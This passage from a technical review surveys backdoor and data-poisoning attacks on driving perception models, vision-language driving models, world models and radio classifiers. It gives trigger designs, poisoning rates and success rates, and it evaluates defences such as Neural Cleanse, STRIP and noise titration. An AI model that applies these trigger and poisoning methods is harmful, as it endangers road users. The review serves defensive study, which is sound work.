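The table shows the average angle between the directions of the correct and predicted lanes for backdoored models. The poison-annotation figures are averages over the poisoning rates, and the last column gives separate results for left bends turned into right bends and the reverse.

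| Model | How it finds lanes | No cones | Cones, poison-annotation | Cones, clean-annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Labels each pixel | 0.8° | 23.1° | 26.8° / 34.9° |
| LaneATT | Adjusts preset lines | 0.6° | 25.7° | 21.3° / 22.4° |
| UltraFast | Picks a position in each row | 0.5° | 18.5° | 30.3° / 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | Outputs a curve | 2.7° | 24.0° | 21.5° / 21.3° |

A car that drove 10 metres on a heading 23 degrees off would end up about 4 metres to one side, more than a lane's width. Models without a backdoor were wrong by at most 4.3 degrees on images with the cones. Even 20 poisoned images produced angles of 16 to 25 degrees. With 100 poisoned images, accuracy on clean images fell from 89.8% to 87.8% for PolyLaneNet and barely changed for LaneATT and UltraFast.

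The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but none of its tables supports this figure. Its appendix reports much lower rates and describes the measure as unsuitable because it also counts lane boundaries that the attack doesn't change. The angles are better evidence, but they are averages, which don't show how many attempts failed, and each test used only 50 images with cones pasted in.

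Han and colleagues tested the backdoor with real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned vehicle made by Weston Robot. In one run, the Weston vehicle's model detected a right bend as a left bend, and the vehicle turned left and hit the roadside trees. These tests show that real cones can activate the backdoor, but its reliability is unknown because the researchers published examples and videos without a count of successes and failures. They also did not report how the models respond to other arrangements of cones, which matters because a carmaker would probably discover the backdoor in road tests if ordinary roadworks set it off.

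### A laser spot on a traffic sign

An attacker has to place cones in advance, and someone may move them. *LaserGuider* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the spot from a laser pointer as the trigger. Someone has to be there to aim the laser, but they can stand well away from the sign, switch the light on just before the car's camera captures the sign, and leave nothing behind.

Xu and colleagues drew artificial laser spots on 806 of 16,130 images of Chinese traffic signs, a poisoning rate of 5%. They changed the labels of the altered images to "stop and yield" and trained a classifier on the poisoned dataset. For the test, one person shone a laser pointer at real signs from more than 30 metres away, avoiding any black lettering, while another photographed the signs with a phone from 5 to 30 metres. This gave 676 photographs with a red, green or blue spot.

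The first version of the attack worked on fewer than 40% of these. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the size, opacity, position and central brightness of the artificial spots. Position mattered most. When the spot was always in the middle of the training images, the classifier associated the trigger with that position. When its position was random, the classifier learned to respond to the spot anywhere on the sign. The final success rates were 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 96%, compared with 96.8% without a backdoor. A classifier trained on clean data never gave the label the attacker wanted, so the light alone did not cause the error.

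These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues chose the settings by how well they worked on the same 676 photographs. The test also used still, cropped pictures. Keeping a spot on a distant sign as a car approaches would be harder, though a brief misreading might be enough if the car memorises signs.

The attacker can also make different colours trigger different results. In one model, a red spot produced "stop and yield" in 80% of photographs and a green spot produced a speed limit in 85%.

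### Triggers for LiDAR and for combined sensors

LiDAR needs a much larger trigger because it measures scattered points. If its beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the scan lines are 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and a small object can fall between them. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier attacks that put a cargo bag measuring 1.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 metres, or an exercise ball 80 centimetres across, on the roof of the car to be hidden. A person would notice either object, though a roof bag would raise little suspicion in the holiday season.

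BadFusion attacks models that combine LiDAR with a camera, using a small square in the camera image as the trigger. Many such models project the LiDAR points onto the image and use the camera's features only at those points, which happens to give some protection against image triggers. Typically only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15 × 15 trigger coincide with a LiDAR point, and which pixels do so varies from image to image. As a result, three older image triggers succeeded only 5 to 8% of the time against one of these models, Focals Conv-F.

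Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the protection with two changes. They put the trigger on the part of the car that returns the most LiDAR points, and made the trigger a single colour so that it hardly matters which pixels the model uses. A separate detector predicts the best place for the trigger from the camera image alone, because an attacker on the road has no access to the victim's LiDAR data.

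The researchers poisoned 15% of the training images in the KITTI dataset and trained the models to draw boxes that were too small around cars with the trigger. The attack succeeded in 95.3% of cases against MVX-Net, 90.5% against Focals Conv-F and 92.4% against EPNet. Versions designed to make the car disappear from MVX-Net's output succeeded in 90 to 95% of cases. The LiDAR data were unaltered throughout but did not protect the models, which had been trained to give the wrong answer when those data were combined with an image containing the trigger.

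The attack lowered MVX-Net's accuracy on inputs without the trigger from 93.8% to 88.7%, which a carmaker might notice, but it did not lower the accuracy of the other two models. Chaturvedi and colleagues added every trigger digitally and did not test the sticker they propose putting on a real car. When the trigger had a less uniform design, like that of an ordinary decal, the attack's success rate against MVX-Net fell to 79.5%.

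### Models that predict or describe the road

Some newer driving systems use a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames from the last few. A second model plans the car's path from the prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in such a world model, with an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet as the trigger. They pasted the rider into the first four frames of a video clip and left the next four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that the rider disappears.

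With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all the predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. The planning model, trained only on clean data, planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of tests. Both errors occurred in 86.2%. The rider was again digitally inserted into recorded scenes. A developer could look for this particular backdoor by checking whether road users in the last observed frame still appear in the predicted ones.

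Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are another new target. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a model answer too late. They overlaid faint reflections, for example of a bicycle or a bus, on 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer. On test images with a reflection, the attack succeeded 0 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. They did not measure how the delay would affect a moving car.

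Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, report a 90% success rate on DriveVLM-Large, with no false activations, with only 2.5% of the training data poisoned. Their trigger combines computer-generated graffiti on a wall with a question in Chinese instead of English. Requiring both makes accidental activation unlikely, but an attacker who paints a wall normally can't control the language of the instructions given to someone else's car. An earlier attack, BadVLMDriver, used only physical objects, such as signage, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025).

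A trigger can also be a movement. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), other vehicles drive in a planned pattern that makes the victim suddenly turn left. Inspecting single images would not reveal such a trigger.

### VillainNet: a backdoor in one configuration

A SuperNet is a network that can change its size while in use because it contains many smaller networks that share parameters. A car might use a large, slow configuration in a storm, when it drives slowly and the images are poor, and a small, fast one in sunshine. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hide a backdoor that works only in configurations the attacker selects.

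Ordinary poisoning does not achieve this, because the shared parameters spread the backdoor to nearly all configurations. VillainNet therefore trains on images with the trigger in two ways at once. It teaches the target configuration $a$ the attacker's answer $t$, and a randomly chosen configuration $b$ the correct answer $y$:

$$\min_\theta\;\delta(a,b)\,L\big(f_b(T(x)),y\big)+\rho\,L\big(f_a(T(x)),t\big)$$

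The distance $\delta(a,b)$ is 0 for identical configurations and 1 for the most different ones, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the attacker's goal. Training therefore suppresses the backdoor strongly in distant configurations and weakly in similar ones. This suits an attacker who wants the backdoor to work in storms but cannot know exactly which configuration the car will use.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested the attack on German traffic signs, with a red square as the trigger. It succeeded 75 to 99.6% of the time in the target configuration and at most 17% of the time in the other configurations, which they used as benchmarks. On a dataset of everyday objects, the attack also worked in a benchmark configuration in one case, succeeding 72% of the time.

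The study's best-known figure is that a defender would have to test 66 configurations on average to find the backdoor. Two very stealthy variants, which would take 167 and 250 tests, raise this average, while half of the twelve variants would take fewer than 30. The calculation also assumes that a test can recognise a backdoored configuration, which is itself difficult. However, the attacker needs to know how the car chooses its configurations, and the carmaker knows this too. If a car switches between only three configurations, the carmaker can test all three.

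Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, a press release from January 2026, describes a scenario in which hackers take control of a taxi and hold its passengers hostage. The experiments showed that a classifier mislabeled small images, and they did not involve a vehicle.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Trigger reconstruction searches for the trigger without knowing what it looks like. For every class $t$, a method called Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class:

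$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $\Delta$ is the replacement pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that class.

Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone can also weaken a backdoor. Data filtering screens for poisoned images before training, usually by comparing the activity that images cause inside a model. While the model is in use, STRIP blends each incoming image with others and raises an alarm if the predicted class hardly changes, because a strong trigger keeps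 producing the same prediction.

Several of these methods depend on classes. Neural Cleanse can try all 66 classes of a sign model, but a lane model has no such list, and the attacker could have chosen any false line. A defender could search for a pattern that turns all lanes 20 degrees to the left, but would have to guess the direction and the angle. With an object detector, a backdoor may shrink, move or delete a box, possibly for only one of the cars in the image. STRIP is also hard to apply to lane models, because two blended road images contain two sets of lane lines and it is unclear what an unchanged answer would be. Pruning and fine-tuning need no classes and can be applied to any network.

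The table shows the main results for the attacks above.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, poison-annotation (SCNN) | Pruning 250 of 1,024 neurons in one layer | Accuracy with cones went from 70.5% to 69.5%, without cones from 94.4% to 92.5% |
| Laser spot | Neural Cleanse | 95% of the other classes needed a smaller patch than the real target |
| Laser spot | Data filtering by activation clustering | Missed 90% of poisoned images, wrongly flagged 29% of clean ones |
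| Laser spot | Data filtering by spectral signatures | Found 8% of poisoned images |
| Laser spot | STRIP | Missed 63% of images with the trigger at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Laser spot | Finding and painting over laser spots | Attack still succeeded in over 48% of cases, and normal accuracy fell by 14% |
| BadFusion (MVX-Net) | Noise or JPEG compression | Attack success went from 95.3% to 94.9% and 95.0% |
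| BadFusion (MVX-Net) | Strong regularisation, then fine-tuning | Attack success went from 95.3% to 93.1% |

Pruning did not remove the backdoor from the lane model. Accuracy with the cones never rose towards 94%, as it would have if the backdoor were gone, and pruning 400 neurons lowered accuracy to 63% with the cones and 78% without them. Activation clustering did worse than chance on the laser images, flagging 29% of all images but only 10% of the poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse failed because it is designed to detect small triggers, and a laser spot covers more of the sign than a typical sticker.

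The researchers who designed each attack also tested the defences, mostly standard ones that others had developed for different triggers. The results are good evidence that a carmaker cannot rely on these methods in their current form, but they are weaker evidence about defences adapted to lane models or combined detectors.

### How a backdoor could reach a carmaker

Carmakers commonly pay outside firms to annotate their images, and Han and colleagues name such firms as a possible source of poisoned data. But a firm that returns only line coordinates cannot add cones to an image or alter its pixels. It could only draw false lines on images that already contain the trigger, which was chosen because it is rare. If the firm also returns the images, the carmaker can compare them with its originals. Both lane attacks are therefore easier for a company that sells images and annotations together.

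Spot checks help against false annotations. If a carmaker inspects a random 5% of the TuSimple images, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one poisoned image if there are 20, and a 99% chance if there are 100. The inspector still has to recognise the false line as sabotage rather than another careless mistake. If the attacker uses image scaling, a person can look at every full-size image without noticing anything. Video for a world model normally has no annotations to check, because the later frames serve as the correct answer.

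LaserGuider assumes that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for developers to download it. This takes little effort, but the attacker cannot control who uses the data, and a carmaker with its own recordings may never need it.

Pre-trained models give an attacker more control than poisoned data alone, because whoever trained the model can use methods such as VillainNet that data poisoning cannot carry out. Developers often share trained SuperNets, since training one can take over a thousand GPU hours. An employee or malware on the training servers could also use these methods, and Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that poisoned updates in federated learning might be another route.

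A carmaker that downloads such a model will usually fine-tune it on its own data, but the BadFusion result suggests that this may not remove a backdoor. Training only the later parts of the system on clean data does not reliably protect it either. The planning model in BadDreamer had never trained on a poisoned example, but it still kept the car moving towards the rider because the prediction it received showed an empty road.

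## Backdoors in models that classify radio signals

A camera can record triggers such as cones and laser spots, but a backdoor in a model that interprets radio signals needs a trigger that an attacker can transmit or that the radio path produces. Researchers have planted such backdoors in models for two classification tasks and in a newer type of radio link that uses neural networks to encode and decode messages.

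### Recognising a modulation or a transmitter

A transmitter encodes bits by changing the amplitude and phase of a radio wave. One simple scheme switches between four phases to carry two bits at a time, while denser schemes use 16 or more combinations of amplitude and phase. A car rarely needs a modulation classifier, which identifies the scheme, to read V2X messages because the standard specifies it. The classifier would be more useful for monitoring, for example to help a roadside unit notice a transmitter that does not belong in the V2X band. *STF-GCN* (2025), a paper on modulation recognition, cites a study that uses a swarm of drones for such monitoring. A backdoor in the classifier could let an illegal transmitter pass as an ordinary one.

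Radio fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters. No two radios have exactly the same analogue circuits, so even two units of the same model sending the same bits produce slightly different waves. In a vehicle, fingerprinting could add a second check to the digital signature. If a thief copies a car's secret key into another radio, the signature remains valid but the fingerprint does not match. Fingerprinting would not expose a malicious owner who sends false feature maps from the car's own radio. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) cites a fingerprinting method for LTE-V2X, and *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) cites a lightweight scheme for V2X. The backdoor experiments on these two tasks used simulated signals or recordings of Wi-Fi and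 other small radios, not vehicle data.

### What a radio trigger has to survive

A receiver records a signal as a series of complex numbers, which hold the wave's amplitude and phase at each moment. If an attacker sends a trigger $t$ while a legitimate transmitter sends $x$, the receiver records

$$y=h_x x+h_t t+n$$

where $n$ is noise, and $h_x$ and $h_t$ describe how each path weakens the wave and shifts its phase. A sticker moves and shrinks with the sign it is on, but a radio trigger from a separate transmitter travels its own path. V2X radios work at around 5.9 GHz, where the wavelength is about 5 centimetres, so lengthening the attacker's path by 2.5 centimetres turns the trigger upside down. Reflections can also cancel each other and make $h_t$ almost zero, an effect called fading. Finally, the trigger has to arrive at the right moment, because a model that learned it at one position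 in the signal may not respond if it arrives a few samples late.

The perturbation budget limits the trigger's power, which engineers express in decibels relative to the signal. A trigger 20 dB below the signal has one hundredth of its power. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is also measured in decibels. At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and at negative values the noise is stronger.

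An attacker can prepare the trigger for the radio path by varying $h_t$, $n$ and the timing during training. This resembles the way printed patterns are designed by averaging over many views, except that here the model learns to respond to the trigger.

### Distortion from an amplifier

The first backdoor in a radio classifier, published in 2019, used a shift in phase as its trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) instead uses distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier, which clips any sample above a maximum amplitude $A$. Before some of the training signals reach the amplifier, the attacker raises every sample within 10% of $A$ to just above $A$. If $A$ is 1, a sample of 0.93 becomes 1.01 and the amplifier clips it to 1, while a sample of 0.85 stays as it is. The effect spreads across the signal's frequencies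 and looks like ordinary distortion. The attacker also relabels the altered signals as the target modulation.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker trains a small network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to predict the distortion, and transmits the predicted distortion at the same time as the legitimate signal.

Salmi and Bogucka simulated 10,000 stretches of signal (symbols) in 11 modulation schemes and attacked one convolutional network. With 5% of the symbols poisoned and an SNR of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. Two older attacks needed poisoning rates of 12% and 15% to do as well. At the 5% rate, the attack's success rate stayed above 92% at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB, and accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of the normal level.

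Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the manipulation happens before the signals are stored, so the attacker does not have to break into the dataset. But the attacker still has to change the labels, which requires some access to the labelling. Salmi and Bogucka also simulated the amplifier and the radio path, and in the test they added the predicted distortion directly to the received symbols. They rely on the 2019 study for the claim that fading does not disturb the trigger.

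### Letting an explanation method place the trigger

In a second paper from March 2026, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka look for the part of the signal where a trigger would have most influence. They use SHAP, which developers normally use to see which parts of an input a model relies on. The attacker has the training data but not the model's parameters.

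1. The attacker divides each symbol of 640 samples into windows, for example 20 windows of 32 samples.
2. It replaces a random selection of windows with windows from other signals and records the model's score for the target modulation.
3. It compares this score with and without the original content of one particular window. If the score is 0.6 with the original and 0.4 with the replacement, that window contributed 0.2.
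4. It repeats the comparison with 100 random selections, averages over many signals, and puts the trigger in the window with the highest average.

The trigger blends a typical window from signals of the target modulation with the direction in which those windows vary most. It was 15 to 24 dB weaker than the signal in the window.

The attack worked on a plain deep network, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. The table compares its success against the convolutional network with that of two older attacks that assume white-box access. Random guessing among 11 schemes would give 9%.

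| SNR | Random-position noise | Fixed pair of patterns | SHAP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The other two models gave similar results. SHAP therefore helps mainly when reception is poor and makes no difference at 16 dB. The paper's poisoning rate of 4% is the share of samples altered within a symbol. The paper does not report the share of training symbols that were poisoned, so the 4% is not comparable with the 5% in the amplifier attack.

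The results at low SNR are surprisingly good, given that at −16 dB the noise has 40 times the power of the signal and more than a thousand times the power of the trigger. A backdoored model might predict the target modulation whenever noise hides the signal, which would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. Accuracy on signals without the trigger would hardly reveal this, because any classifier is poor at that noise level. Neither paper reports how often the backdoored model predicted the target for those signals, so the figures at higher SNR are more convincing.

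### A poisoned fingerprinting model for unknown victims

Fingerprinting needs many labelled recordings, and a model trained in one place often works less well in another. Developers can reduce both problems by downloading a pre-trained model that has learned general features from unlabelled signals. This model turns each signal into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier to identify the device from it.

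*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that put the backdoor in the pre-trained model. The attacker has none of the victim's recordings, does not know which devices the victim wants to recognise, and cannot influence the victim's training. The attacker does use a small set of unlabelled signals from elsewhere, so "data-free" means only that the attack needs none of the victim's data.

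The attacker chooses several triggers $t_j$ and, for each one, a fixed representation $e_j$. It then retrains the clean model $f_\theta$ into a backdoored one, $f_{\theta'}$:

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\sum_{x\in D_c}\lVert f_{\theta'}(x)-f_\theta(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\sum_{x\in D_j}\lVert f_{\theta'}(x+t_j)-e_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is over the clean signals $D_c$ and keeps their representations unchanged. The second is over the signals $D_j$ that carry trigger $j$ and moves all their representations to $e_j$. Suppose each representation is two numbers and the victim's classifier later assigns signals with representations near (−5, 0) to radio C. If $e_1$ is (−5, 0), the classifier will assign every signal with the first trigger to radio C, whichever radio sent it.

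The attacker cannot know in advance which radio that will be, so Zhao and colleagues choose eight representations that lie far apart, which makes different triggers more likely to lead to different devices. Most of the representations are cosine waves of different frequencies, which point in unrelated directions, or inverted copies of those waves. The triggers are short stretches of random noise, about 22 dB below the signal.

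Fine-tuning on the victim's own clean signals has little reason to change the model's response to a trigger, because those signals contain none.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine model configurations on five datasets of 10 to 130 devices, covering Wi-Fi and LoRa, a long-range radio for small devices. They poisoned 10% of the attacker's signals. The backdoored models misidentified 73 to 99% of signals with a trigger, depending on the model and dataset. On the largest dataset, one backdoored model correctly identified 98.7% of clean signals but only 1.2% of those with a trigger. Adding triggers to signals lowered the accuracy of clean models by less than 6% on average, so most of the effect came from the backdoor.

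Some of the lower rates are close to the maximum possible. If a trigger makes the classifier name the same device every time, and there are ten devices with equal numbers of signals, a tenth of the answers will be right by chance, so the success rate cannot average more than 90%. The eight triggers made the classifier name between two and eight different devices. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 6 percentage points, and in half the cases it did not fall.

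An impostor that added a trigger to its own transmissions might be accepted as a registered device, but it could not choose which one beforehand. The researchers added the triggers to recorded signals by computer and did not test the attack over the air, so the experiment does not show whether the triggers would still work after passing through a separate radio path.

### When networks encode the message

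An ordinary digital link compresses an image and adds error-correcting bits so that the receiver can recover the compressed data exactly. If reception becomes too poor, the link fails abruptly. Semantic communication is meant to convey the image's meaning rather than its exact bits. An encoder network turns the image directly into radio symbols, and a decoder network rebuilds the image or extracts only what the receiver needs, such as the type of object. The two networks are trained together with simulated noise between them, and quality then declines gradually as reception worsens. The main attraction for connected vehicles is that it needs less radio capacity.

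The decoder has learned what images look like, so it can output a convincing image that the sender never sent. Early attacks put the trigger in the image. *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022) reports that both such an attack and normal transmission become more successful as reception improves. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications* (2024), the trigger changes the reconstruction. Both attacks require the attacker to alter what the sender transmits.

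*CSBA* (2024), a covert attack designed for connected vehicles, uses an object already in the image, such as a road sign, as its trigger, so it needs no added pattern. The decoder rebuilds the scene without that object. If the van at the junction sent its camera view this way, the approaching car might receive an otherwise normal picture of the street with the stop sign missing. The paper reports that the attack works under various channel conditions and poisoning rates.

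### Poor reception as the trigger

*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition of the radio channel as the trigger, so the attacker never alters the image. One version of the backdoor responds to a certain noise level, and the other responds to a type of fading, such as fading from the many reflections in dense city streets.

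The attacker has full control of training. In each batch, a share $P$ of the encoded images passes through a simulated channel with the trigger condition, and the decoder learns to output one fixed target image for all of them. The rest pass through a normal channel, and the decoder learns to rebuild them correctly. When the trigger condition is present, the decoder only has to recognise it and output a memorised image, without recovering anything from the symbols, so the false image is often sharper than the images it rebuilds.

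Wan and colleagues tested this attack on standard sets of digits and photographs over simulated channels. They mentioned driving only as an example of a possible use. When the normal task used an SNR of 15 dB and an SNR of −15 dB was the trigger, the attack succeeded in all cases on the two simpler datasets and in over 99% of cases on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On small photographs, poisoning 1% of the samples was enough for a success rate of at least 99.9%. The attack also worked on four other semantic communication systems.

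The noise version had little effect on normal transmission. The fading version was easier to notice because it lowered the PSNR of normal images from 43.3 dB to between 37.4 and 39.9 dB. Wan and colleagues call the concealment excellent because a classifier still recognised the images almost as well as before.

An attacker can activate the noise version with a jammer. Without the backdoor, a jammer that strong would make the received image unusable, which would reveal the problem, but with the backdoor the receiver outputs a clean false image. The fading version needs no attacker nearby because driving into a city could activate it, but this also makes it likely to appear in a carmaker's own road tests. A single fixed picture would also be conspicuous in a video stream, unless the receiver used only occasional images. The paper's scenario of removing obstacles would require a different backdoor,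 closer to CSBA.

### A waveform that affects one sender

In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, published in June 2026, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues attack a receiver that serves two transmitters at once. The two signals arrive added together, and a separate decoder for each transmitter extracts that transmitter's image and the image's class. In some training steps, the attacker adds a fixed random waveform and makes the second decoder learn a false class, while the first still learns the correct one. The attacker again needs influence over the training labels.

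The researchers used small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and simulated independent fading for both transmitters and the trigger. The trigger made the second decoder output the false class with high success over a broad range of powers and poisoning rates, while the first decoder output that class only about 10% of the time, as expected by chance. Average accuracy when the trigger was absent fell by 0.07%. The rebuilt images changed little, so a person looking at them would see the right object beside the wrong class.

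The attack's success rate fell almost to chance if the trigger arrived at a different offset from the one used in training. The attacker can avoid this by varying the offset during training. With a trigger 10 dB below the signal and a poisoning rate of 10%, training over a range of 5 positions kept 94.6% of the original success rate, and a range of 10 kept 91.5%. A moving attacker would still have to time the waveform to within the range used in training.

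### Defences with and without clean data

The table lists the main defence results and what each defender needs. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering are the same methods that did poorly against the laser trigger. The last row covers an older type of attack that uses a small patch in the transmitted image.

| Attack | Defence | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier distortion | Neural Cleanse | White-box access, clean signals | Highest anomaly score 1.13, with an alarm above 2 |
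| Amplifier distortion | STRIP | Model outputs, clean signals | Average entropy 1.81 with the trigger, 1.83 without |
| Amplifier distortion | Activation clustering | Internal activations | Separation score 0.07, with over 0.4 expected for detection |
| SHAP-guided | Activation clustering | Internal activations | Detection rate of 8% |
| Fingerprinting | STRIP | Model outputs, clean signals | Entropy changed by at most 0.054 |
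| Fingerprinting | Fine-tuning | White-box access, clean labelled signals | Slight drop for one type of model after retraining 60% of its parameters |
| Channel condition | Pruning up to 40% and 8-bit compression | White-box access | Success stayed near 100% |
| Over-the-air waveform | Training with random triggers | Control of training, correct labels | Success fell to about chance |
| Image patch | MROP | White-box access | Success fell from 99.99% to 0% |

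Neural Cleanse missed the amplifier trigger because clipping changes each signal differently, leaving no single pattern to find. All three standard methods detected one of the older attacks that Salmi and Bogucka used for comparison, so they can work against some radio triggers. The results in their two papers are less independent than they look, since both report the same range of anomaly scores, 0.92 to 1.13, and the same 54% confidence for STRIP, even though the triggers and signal settings differ.

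Zhao and colleagues did not test pruning for fingerprinting because it may make the model less accurate, though they acknowledge that it can remove backdoors. A carmaker might accept lower accuracy in exchange for security.

Sagduyu and colleagues defend against backdoors by adding random waveforms to the received signal during training while keeping the correct classes, so the decoder learns to ignore such waveforms. This worked even though the attacker continued to poison other training steps. Accuracy without an attack was 0.32% higher than in a system that had never been attacked, perhaps because the disturbed examples made the decoder more robust in general. The defender does not know the exact trigger but trains the decoder on the same kind of random waveform. The researchers did not test a trigger with a different structure.

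**Noise titration.** To detect a channel-triggered backdoor, Wan and colleagues feed the decoder pure noise of increasing strength and run an image classifier on the output. A clean decoder produces nothing recognisable, but a backdoored one starts to output its target image once the noise is strong enough, and the classifier becomes confident. The tester must be able to run the decoder and needs a separate classifier, but does not need clean training data or access to the decoder's parameters. The method does not remove the backdoor. Wan and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and they warn that an attacker could train the backdoor to evade the test. Because the test varies only the noise, it might also miss a backdoor that responds to fading.

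In *MROP* (Yang, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the sender keeps a copy of the decoder and simulates the transmission before sending the image. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, an optimiser searches for the smallest set of pixels whose removal lets the rest be rebuilt correctly, then fills the gap. On small photographs, this raised image quality outside the patch from 9.7 dB to 28.4 dB when the patch was always in the centre, and to 24.7 dB when its position varied. An older method that masks the most influential pixels still let at least 53% of attacks with a central patch succeed.

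The search takes 250 steps for each suspicious image, which could be too slow for a stream of camera images. The sender's simulation also cannot detect a trigger that enters later, on the radio path. Even CSBA might pass the check, because a 20 by 20 pixel sign covers 0.15% of a 512 by 512 image and its disappearance would add little to the average error.

*Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SemBugger and a defence with a mathematical guarantee. In the attack, the strength of a faint pattern selects one of four false images. With 20% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time in good reception. The defence adds random noise to every image before encoding, which disrupts the pattern. It needs neither clean data nor access to the model's parameters.

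The guarantee covers any trigger whose total size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, is at most

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_0$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy clean image does not turn into one of the attacker's targets, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their $\sigma$ of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a $p_0$ of 0.99, $R$ is 0.58. Spread over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, that allows a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 per value. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels that changes each of its 48 values by half the scale has a size of 3.5, far outside the guarantee. A channel condition or an over-the-air waveform does not change the input image at all, so the guarantee does not apply to either.

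## Perturbed inputs and poisoned training in radio beam selection

Classifying radio signals is mostly a task for monitoring stations, but beam selection affects a car's own data link. If the model picks a poor beam, the link slows down or fails.

### Why the beam has to be narrow

Millimetre waves weaken quickly with distance and are easily blocked by walls and vehicles, so a base station has to concentrate its power in the car's direction. It sends the same signal from many antennas with slightly different phases, chosen so that the waves add up in one direction and largely cancel in others. With 32 antennas in a row, the signal in the chosen direction can be 32 times as strong as from one antenna with the same total power. The beam is about 3 degrees wide, which is a little under 3 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A car driving across it there at 50 km/h leaves it in a fifth of a second.

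The base station chooses from a fixed list of beams. If $h$ describes the radio path from each antenna to the car and $w_y$ holds the antenna phases for beam $y$, the best beam is

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;|h^Hw_y|^2$$

where $h^Hw_y$ is the sum of all the waves that reach the car.

A poor beam lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which limits the data rate. In theory, a link can carry at most $\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$ bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If the signal dropped from 100 times the noise power (20 dB) to ten times (10 dB), this limit would fall from 6.7 to 3.5 bits per second per hertz. On a 500 MHz channel, the ideal rate would fall from 3.3 to 1.7 gigabits per second.

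A base station can find the best beam by trying them all. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) states that 5G allows 5 milliseconds for sweeping 64 beams, so 128 beams take about 10. The station has to repeat the sweep as the car moves. A car at 50 km/h moves only 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, but if the link needs a new beam every 50 milliseconds, sweeping takes up a fifth of the time. If the car has a directional antenna too, the station has to test pairs of beams, and 256 pairs would take 20 milliseconds.

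### Predicting the beam

A beam-selection model replaces most of this search with a prediction. The strengths of a few test beams are useful inputs because they all depend on where the car is and what reflects the signal. The car's position also helps, but it doesn't show whether a lorry is blocking the direct path. A camera or LiDAR can detect the lorry. The model scores every beam, and the station either uses the highest-scoring beam or briefly tests the best few.

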